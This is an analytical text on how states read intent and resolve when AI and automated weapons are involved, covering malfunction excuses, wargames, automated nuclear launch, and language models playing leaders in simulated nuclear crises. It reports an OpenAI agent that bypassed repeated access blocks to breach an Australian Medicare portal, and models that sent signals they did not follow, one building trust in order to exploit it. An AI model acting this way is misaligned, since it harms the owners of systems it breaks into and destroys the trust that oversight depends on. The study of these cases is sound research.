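That evening, the rival's foreign minister calls to say that the software malfunctioned. If governments said this only when it was true, the estimated probability that the rival is hostile would fall to 0.05, because only 8 of the 160 malfunctions in the table involve a hostile rival.

An attacker therefore has a strong incentive to make the same call. If everyone who causes a collision blames the software, the call carries no information and the estimate goes back to 0.47. The attacker still gains, because without the possibility of a malfunction the estimate would have been 0.80 and the other government would have struck back. For the same reason, a state planning a limited attack might choose to use an uncrewed boat, and might not mind if the boat was already known for malfunctioning.

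A state whose boat really did malfunction would like analysts to put the probability that the act was deliberate at 0.05, but it faces an estimate of 0.47 even if it tells the truth. It may even prefer to say nothing, since admitting the fault would embarrass its navy and reveal a weakness to its rival, so analysts should not treat silence as a confession.

The excuse also loses value as attackers come to rely on it. Suppose hostile rivals notice that they can escape punishment, and the probability that they order a collision rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The estimate after a collision then rises to exactly 0.50, where the government is indifferent between striking and waiting. Any further increase would lead it to strike, including against states that are telling the truth.

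The same worry arises about companies. After OpenAI models attacked an outside organisation during a test in July 2026, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, warned that institutions must not use "The AI went rogue" to shift responsibility.

### When the claim can still help

A claim of malfunction is more informative if the rival backs it with an action that an attacker would not want to take. Suppose the foreign minister offers to withdraw every boat of the same type from the strait. Assume that 90 per cent of governments whose boat had malfunctioned would do this, but only 20 per cent of those that had ordered the collision, because most of the latter still need the boats. If the boats leave, the estimate of hostility falls from 0.47 to 0.21, roughly where it was before the collision. If the rival blames the software but keeps the boats there, the estimate rises to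 0.73.

An offer to withdraw the boats helps analysts infer intent only if withdrawing would spoil the attacker's plan. If the attacker wanted to disable one particular coastguard vessel, it has already succeeded and can withdraw the boats without giving up much. Analysts learn much more from the offer when they suspect the attacker wants to stay in the strait.

A claim that nobody fully believes may also be useful if both governments want to stop. Suppose the coastguard's government has publicly promised to answer any attack. Its leader would face an audience cost for ignoring one, but that cost might be smaller if he could tell voters that the collision was an accident. The other government could withdraw without appearing to give in to a threat. Neither leader has to be sure of the cause, so long as both prefer this explanation to fighting. The explanation is easiest to use early, before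 either side has retaliated, and a channel set up in advance for reporting incidents could help it arrive in time.

The explanation that a machine caused the action is harder to use if many people have died or if a government gave the same explanation after an earlier collision. It also won't help when one side wants war. A government that accepts a false explanation to calm things down may give an attacker more time to prepare.

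### How practitioners judge machine accidents

*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) presents evidence against the example's assumption that a government would be more lenient if it thought a machine was at fault. The evidence comes from two survey experiments on American national security experts. In a survey experiment, researchers give people versions of a scenario that differ in a chosen detail and compare the answers.

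One comparison concerned an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only humans operated it. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of AI systems that go wrong than of people who make similar mistakes.

The scenario described the event as an accident, so the experts who gave harsher answers did not necessarily suspect a hidden attack. They may have blamed the rival's leaders for fielding a weapon they could not control. In the earlier example, a government might put the chance of hostility at only 0.05 and still want to retaliate, to make the rival more careful. Retaliating for accidents could encourage states to test their weapons properly, but it would also give them less reason to be candid when something went wrong.

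If other governments react in the same way, a government looking for an excuse would do better to blame a sailor than a machine, even if no sailor was involved. But the experiment compared two kinds of accident, so it does not establish that experts would punish a machine's error as severely as a deliberate attack. An attacker might still prefer claiming a malfunction to admitting the attack.

In the other comparison, experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the Americans' intelligence than when people had. An American government might therefore hesitate more if its AI, rather than its human analysts, concluded that an officer had ordered the collision. For a government that uses AI to investigate a rival's AI accident, the two effects would work against each other, and the experiments do not establish which would be stronger.

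In the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a short video summary of the research, Lin-Greenberg points out that theories of how states behave often rest on what leaders perceive or misperceive about a rival. Survey answers are limited evidence of those perceptions, because the experts had lost no troops and faced no deadline. They also all judged from the American side, and officials elsewhere might think differently.

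### When players do not know how the rival uses AI

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

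The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information about everything except Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple had built it into its decision-making. Purple's moves followed a script that the players did not know about, and they became more violent in each of three rounds, whatever Green did.

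In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in the average severity of those responses, meaning that chance alone could plausibly explain any differences. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response.

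The averages hid differences between the two groups. On a severity scale from 1 to 6, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. Players who did not know chose level 3 more often, 23 times (60 per cent of their choices) against 14 (36 per cent). CSIS interprets this as probing, with players using moderate pressure to find out what Purple could do and how determined it was. The same group also put more effort into diplomatic contact to reduce its uncertainty about the AI.

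Purple then bombarded an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the last round it attacked across the region and hit Green's own satellites, radars and airfields. The groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly in either round, nor did their choice of which parts of Purple's military network to attack. Their conventional military responses did differ significantly in the last round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that would leave Purple a way out. Those who did not know hit harder and argued that they were "escalating to de-escalate".

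The exercise tested how people behave when they do not know how a rival's AI will interpret their next move and help answer it. Purple made its intention to attack clear by announcing that its first strikes were limited and threatening broader ones, so the players did not have to decide whether a machine had caused its actions by accident. The exercise may support a warning about probing, since a move meant to test the rival's systems could look like the start of an attack.

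The one significant difference is also weak evidence. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge made no difference and each comparison had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26 per cent. Players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The null results are weak evidence too, because with only 29 players even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected. CSIS calls for more participants, including more from outside the United States, and for scenarios with different levels of AI capability.

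### Responding before the attacker is known

A government may have to respond to an incident without knowing which state, if any, was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. In two-hour sessions, the 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

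In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. Nobody knew who was behind them. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

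The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forcefully to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China to join a broad coalition against the terrorists. If uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The participants did not think they could mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

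They therefore looked for what they called no-regret responses, which would make sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The example of the collision in the strait shows why such measures appeal to a government. Suppose that striking a rival that is not hostile would mean a loss of 10, and so would doing nothing about a hostile one. With the estimate of hostility at 0.47, the expected loss is 5.3 from striking and 4.7 from doing nothing. If extra defences add a loss of 1 but halve the damage a hostile rival can do, their expected loss is 1 plus 0.47 × 5, or 3.35. The defences have the lowest expected loss of the three, and the government can still strike later if better evidence arrives.

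"No regret" may be too generous a name, though. The participants worried that emergency shutdowns could cause economic and social damage, and they were not sure that the government could shut down selected systems at all. A rival might also mistake the hardening of military communications for preparations to attack.

Waiting was also hard because, the participants said, not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. They wanted ways to quickly trace AI agents to their origin or owner and to establish whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Many thought this might require help from AI companies, since much of the expertise was in the private sector.

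Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what officials would need. It had no comparison group, so it cannot measure how much uncertainty about the attacker changes a decision. The scenario's writers had also decided in advance that uncontrolled agents were to blame, so the outcome cannot be used to estimate how likely that explanation would be in a real attack.

### An explanation that took 84 days

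An incident in Australia gives some idea of how long it can take to explain what an AI agent has done. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent bypassed repeated access blocks.

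EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June 2026. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later, or 83 days after the date in the documents, which place the breach in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. The company said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

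Much of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days (in Australian time) after the agent entered the portal, following a review of what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another 29 days to send an email, which went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at the responsible agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

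An organisation can therefore be unable to explain what its AI has done because it does not yet know that anything happened. Even if OpenAI had written to the government on the day it documented the breach, the explanation would have come nearly eight weeks late, whereas in the strait the analysts have until evening. A lack of agreed rules may explain part of the remaining delay. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI, responding to a different incident, had argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing models' unintended behaviour.

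OpenAI's explanation had one advantage over the foreign minister's telephone call, because it disclosed a breach that the Australian government had not detected and that the company might have been able to keep quiet. A hostile party would have had less reason to disclose it, so the disclosure is better evidence of good faith than an excuse offered after being caught. Cyprus Mail reports that Albanese was nevertheless "deeply disappointed" by the delay and conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

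The case is not evidence about how governments behave in a crisis, because a private company's agent had entered a friendly country's website and no military dispute was under way. For almost three months, Australian officials drew no conclusions about OpenAI's intentions because they did not know there was anything to explain. A navy whose boat had just rammed a foreign ship would hear about it within minutes and know which boat to examine, although it might still struggle to establish why the software had steered the boat into the ship.

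## Threats that take people out of danger or out of the decision

The patrol boat that rammed the coastguard vessel had no crew aboard, and perhaps nobody on shore was steering it either. Taking people out of danger affects a signal differently from taking them out of the decision. A navy that flies a drone by remote control keeps its people out of danger but still in charge. On a crewed destroyer whose missiles fire automatically at any ship crossing a line, people are in danger but don't make the decision to fire. A boat that steers itself and picks its own targets takes people out of both the danger and the decision.

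A deployment that keeps people out of danger may be a weaker signal of resolve, because the government risks less by ordering it. A threat may be stronger when people are taken out of the decision to carry it out, since this can make it harder for the government to back down.

### Deployments without crews

In the earlier example of a costly signal, a cost of 5 deterred an irresolute state but not a resolute one. Suppose sending a crewed ship costs 1 in fuel and wear, and the government counts the danger to the crew as a further cost of 4. The total is 5, so only a resolute state would send the ship. An uncrewed ship costs only 1, so both kinds of state would send it, and the rival would learn nothing about the state's resolve from seeing it.

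Putting a crew on a ship may also commit the government to respond if the ship is attacked, because sailors' deaths are harder to ignore than the loss of an uncrewed ship. A rival therefore knows that attacking a crewed ship carries a greater risk of war.

RAND drew a related lesson from a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players faced a future in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that switching to uncrewed systems may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both could be true if allies care mainly about what the forces can do, while rivals think about what would follow an attack on those forces.

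In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether military planners respond differently when a drone is shot down than when a crewed aircraft is. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a US ally with which Katunia had a territorial dispute. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

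All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. One drone team moved later flights further from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed action at the United Nations, threatened sanctions and planned fighter escorts for future drones. The third put American forces in the region on higher alert and flew another reconnaissance mission to show resolve, and the fourth sent a show of force towards the disputed area.

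Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven teams are too few for the usual statistical inference. But if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35 (about 3 per cent). He also reports that survey experiments on military officers supported the result.

The discussions within the teams fit his explanation less well. He expected people who had lost only a drone to worry less about looking weak, but three of the four drone teams raised that concern. Six of the seven teams feared that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation, including two that recommended strikes anyway. Only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and two of those three also wanted to punish Katunia. The deaths seem to have changed what the players wanted to do to Katunia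 more than how dangerous they thought retaliation would be.

Lin-Greenberg describes a similar contrast in real events. Turkey shot down a Russian drone that strayed into its airspace in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The incidents also differed in other ways. The jet, for instance, was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, which may have made restraint harder.

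If a rival expects this pattern, it may think it can shoot down a drone without starting a war. Patrolling the strait with drones is therefore weaker evidence that a state would fight for it than patrolling with crewed aircraft. If the state holds back after losing a drone, that is also weak evidence that it would give way over something more important. Lin-Greenberg expects this restraint to have limits, because repeated losses could damage a state's ability to operate and lead it to respond more forcefully.

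Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. If he is right, analysts will have more incidents to interpret but may learn less from each about the rival's willingness to fight a war.

Weapons that keep a government's own forces out of danger can still make some threats more believable. A government that threatens drone strikes could carry them out without risking any pilots, so even one with fairly weak resolve might do so. Its rival would have good reason to expect the strikes but little reason to conclude that the government would accept heavy losses if the fighting spread.

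### Autonomy settings as a show of resolve

The players in RAND's game also put their systems on different autonomous settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. A commander who allows a missile battery to fire without his approval gives up some of his ability to hold back, which is one way to make a threat that leaves something to chance.

Such a signal is hard to send because a satellite can photograph a ship leaving port but not a change in software. The rival would have to take the commander's word for it or infer the setting from how fast the battery reacted, by which time the battery might already have fired. The commander may also be able to reverse the setting in seconds, which would make it a weak commitment.

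RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with Yuna Wong, the lead author of the wargame report, explains that the game's designers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead, the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage, until people died. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". This change fits the reactions of Lin-Greenberg's teams.

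RAND calls this inadvertent escalation and attributes it to the speed of the autonomous systems. "Accidental escalation" would be a closer description where a machine took a step that no leader intended. A rival might also mistake that step for another deliberate show of resolve, since the players were using autonomy to show resolve too.

Laird, who contributed to the RAND report, argues in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that when machines fight faster than leaders can decide, leaders have little time to exchange messages or look for a way out. Fear of a sudden attack could also lead a state to strike first. A commander who switches weapons to autonomous operation to look resolute might therefore convince the rival that waiting would be too dangerous. The game shows how this kind of escalation could happen, but a single exploratory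 exercise cannot show how often it would.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a Cold War Soviet system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), once someone had activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was down, the system was designed to presume they were dead and transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form.

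Writers disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Some popular accounts describe it as a machine that fires by itself, as the name Dead Hand suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous, although they mention it alongside the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which no human can stop. In their description, the official in the bunker still has to launch the missiles, and elsewhere they cite Perimeter as an example of giving launch authority to lower-level commanders.

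The disagreement matters because an attacker would have to consider whether the official would obey. The official might hesitate, even with his country in ruins. A fully automatic system would remove that possibility, but it would also remove an official who could notice that a sensor had failed.

Perimeter's purpose was defensive. A system meant to guarantee retaliation can do so even if the enemy doesn't know about it, although it would then deter nobody. A government that wants to use an automated launch system to win territory, however, has to tell its rival about the system and be believed.

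### Automated nuclear threats over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation would make such an aggressive threat more effective. They argue that a computer, unlike a leader, does not consider the consequences of a nuclear war unless someone programs it to. Giving it the launch decision is therefore an extreme way of tying hands.

They tested this in three survey experiments using a scenario set in 2030, after Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

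For Study 1, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 British citizens and compared the answers of people who had read different versions of the text. Respondents read explicit statements about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those statements for Study 2, in February 2024, because the wording might have exaggerated the contrast and because a real system might have an override. Study 3, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

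| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Significantly lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

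In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. But between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat, automated or not, pushes these answers close to their limits.

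Study 2 found the same pattern on most questions. People found the automated threat more believable, but it is unclear whether they were more willing to give in to it, because the estimated fall in support for crossing the line was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The result was reversed among MPs, who were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, although they did not find it significantly more believable. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), gives the MPs' average estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon as 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without. Their average estimates of the risk of an accident were 28.2 and 26.3 per cent, and neither difference was significant.

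That version also reports how MPs responded to a vaguer warning, in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. Making the nuclear threat explicit raised the estimate by a small but statistically significant amount, and automating it added almost nothing.

The mixed results do not fit well with the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters when the threat came from something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. The experiment did not test either explanation. MPs also saw both versions, so some may have felt they should answer differently the second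 time, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such effects are usually small.

### When the target cannot tell whether the machine is on

The experiments gave respondents information that a real government might not have. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the launch system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this wording to compare strong forms of the two threats, and they accept that doubt about the system could make the automated threat less effective.

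A target may not need to be sure, though. Suppose that Britain would suffer a loss of 10 if it abandoned Estonia and a loss of 100 if Russia used a nuclear weapon. It does better to give way if the chance that Russia would carry out the threat is above 0.10. Suppose also that this chance is 0.05 if Putin keeps control and 0.90 if an automated system is active. The missing 0.10 allows for faults and for sensors that fail to detect NATO's move. If *q* is the probability that the system is active, Britain should give way when:

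0.90*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) > 0.10

This is true when *q* is greater than 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.059, so it is enough to believe there is about a 6 per cent chance that the system is active.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If there were an even chance that someone would stop an active system in time, the chance of a launch might be 0.45, and the required belief would rise to 12.5 per cent. If giving way over Estonia would invite further demands, raising the total loss to 30, Britain would need to be about 29 per cent sure that the system was active. The MPs' estimates also differed greatly from those in the example. Someone who already saw a 38.5 per cent chance of nuclear use under Putin's control, and would accept only 10 per cent, would give way even without automation.

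Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that their results suggest a "reasonable non-zero probability" of automation might be enough to make a target consider backing down. The example shows how that could be true, but the experiments did not test it, because they never varied how sure respondents could be that the system was on. A test would need to give different groups different levels of confidence. The MPs' answers are a reason for caution, because even when they were told that the system was active, they did not find the threat significantly more believable.

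A low threshold also makes bluffing attractive. If a 6 per cent belief that the threat is real is enough, a state could announce an automated system it had never built and get the same concession without the danger. The target should allow for this. Suppose 5 per cent of the states that might make such a threat have an active system, and all of those states announce it. If half of the other states falsely announce one, the chance that an announcement is true is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5 per cent, and Britain should still give way. If all of the other states do so, the chance is only 5 per cent, the same as before any announcement, and Britain should stand firm.

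Bluffing would keep working in this example until about 84 per cent of the states without a system were doing it. If Britain initially put the chance that its opponent had a system at 10 per cent instead of 5, it would give way however many states were bluffing, and even if no state had announced a system. A government that followed this rule would give way to almost any nuclear power that threatened it. It therefore has a strong reason to look for better evidence, and to consider the risk of future blackmail, before it yields.

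Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a target may doubt that leaders have given up control over such a decision, since leaders rarely want to. A state is also unlikely to share the system's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it, and outsiders would find the claim extremely hard to verify. But rapid progress in AI makes the claim technically plausible, and it is easier to believe from a leader who is losing a war or from an autocrat known to distrust his own military. Leaders who make the claim in public stake their reputations on it, and if they are caught lying, targets will be more suspicious of the next announcement.

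### Whether giving way brings safety

The target also has to believe the assurance that comes with the threat, that Russia will not launch if NATO holds back. If Putin controls the weapons, he can ask about an ambiguous flight and decide to wait, whereas an automated system acts on what its sensors detect. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it was a computer error and decided not to report it to his superiors. A fully automatic system would launch without an officer judging whether the alarm was false.

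Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help the state making the threat, since the target might back down to avoid one. But backing down removes the danger only if someone then turns the system off. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by more than 13 points if it did not. So on average, automation did not increase the extra danger respondents saw in crossing the line. They may have opposed crossing it more strongly for other reasons, such as a general wish to keep away from a frightening system.

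If the target can't inspect the system, it can't be sure how to comply. The threat in the experiments covered the "deployment of strike aircraft", but NATO might not know whether the software would count a training flight or a move between bases as a deployment. If NATO did hold back, it would not know whether Russia had switched the system off or only claimed to have done so.

A system that nobody can stop weakens the assurance further, because Putin cannot promise to switch it off once NATO complies. If he can switch it off, he could also do so at the last moment after NATO has crossed the line, so the system does not really commit him to carrying out the threat. A system that shut down automatically on a fixed date would ease this dilemma, provided NATO believed that it would shut down then.

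With an automated launcher, the assurance also weakens over time, whereas Schelling observed that in an ordinary deterrent threat it becomes more convincing with each quiet day. Each day brings another chance that a false alarm will trigger a launch. If that chance were 5 per cent a month, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year would be 46 per cent. NATO would have to weigh that danger against the risks of attacking the launcher or disabling its sensors, either of which might itself trigger a launch.

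## How language models signal and deceive in simulated crises

In the Estonia experiments, a human leader made the threat and software was set up to carry it out. A government could also use a language model earlier, to draft a threat and recommend what to do if the rival ignores it. The rival would then want to know how closely the model's recommended action matches the threat it drafted. The signal-action gap is the difference between what an actor announces and what it then does. Governments do not publish such advice, so researchers study the gap by having models play national leaders in simulated crises.

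### Earlier experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, gave language models control of eight simulated countries. In each simulation, one of five models ran all eight countries, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI research institute. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed statistically significant escalation early on, and some of it was sudden. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

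*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The models also failed to reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

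### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a game that records what a model announces separately from what it does. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

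The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had the larger army. The crises included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a plot to overthrow the government.

Each turn had three steps. In the reflection step, a model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own forecasting skill. It then predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence. In the last step, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The signal consisted of an announced move, a statement of what the state would do under certain conditions, and a short public declaration.

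The models picked their moves from 30 options described in words. Each option had a score, hidden from the models, that ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A return to pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, and a single tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450.

Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action taken. A signal therefore could not mislead an opponent about that turn's move. It could only influence later turns, by building a reputation or warning of a future response. In a real crisis, a government often hears a threat before it has to act, so the game is a better test of reputation than of bluffing.

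Whenever a model chose an action scoring 125 or more, the level at which a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how risky the model had judged the situation. The model was told that the change was an accident, but its opponent saw only the higher action.

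### How often actions matched announcements

Actions matched signals about 70 per cent of the time overall. The averages hide large differences between the models, shown here with their results against other models:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went beyond the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
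| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Gemini's actions exceeded its signals about as often as they fell short of them, so its announcements were a poor guide to its behaviour. The other models rated Gemini's recent signals "highly credible" only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude and 52 per cent for GPT-5.2.

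Claude was more likely to do what it had signalled when the stakes were low. When its actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. It went beyond what it had announced in 70 per cent of actions scoring between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust over small matters and exploiting it over large ones. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his shorter account of the study, quotes a passage in which Claude wrote that its opponent expected restraint and that its sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation". Such passages support his interpretation, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice.

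His scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal, but the options are much closer together at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A model that announced a formal protest (3) and then sent troops across the border (50) would have counted as matching its signal. One that announced the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and then carried out a nuclear test (250) would not, although the test was only one step higher.

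Claude's figures are also grouped by the action it took, but an opponent has to judge from what Claude announced. Suppose a state announces a conventional attack 100 times, carries one out 90 times and uses a nuclear weapon the other 10 times. All of its nuclear strikes go beyond what it announced, yet an opponent who believed every announcement would be right 90 times out of 100. To know how far to trust Claude's signals, an opponent would need figures showing how often Claude did what it announced, grouped by the type of signal.

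Accidents may also have added to the apparent deception. There were 46, and each raised an action by at least 50 points. The match rates and the approximate number of decisions by each model imply that about 105 actions went beyond their signals. Accidents could account for up to 44 per cent of those cases if the match rates, like the totals for nuclear use, count the final action after any accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to the nuclear-use totals, since the accidents could only increase escalation.

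### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win, though half of them ended in an outright win well before then. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. Against Claude, it lost three games without a deadline and won three with one. GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one.

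The numbers are small, but chance alone does not explain this very well. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread randomly among its 12 games against other models, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance that all six came in games with deadlines.

Payne suspects that this pattern comes from training in which people rate a model's answers. If raters preferred cautious answers, GPT-5.2 may have learned to hold back unless defeat looks certain. On the last turn of the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training caused the pattern.

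The deadline may not have been the cause either, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one, both players were told that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the instructions mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. A cleaner test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

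One game from the Regime Survival scenario, in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government, illustrates how hard GPT-5.2 was to read. Its opponent was Gemini, and the limit was 20 turns:

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175: deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350: threaten a nuclear strike | 80: full-scale conventional assault | 80 |
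| 19 | 725: several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 | 1,000: strategic nuclear war |

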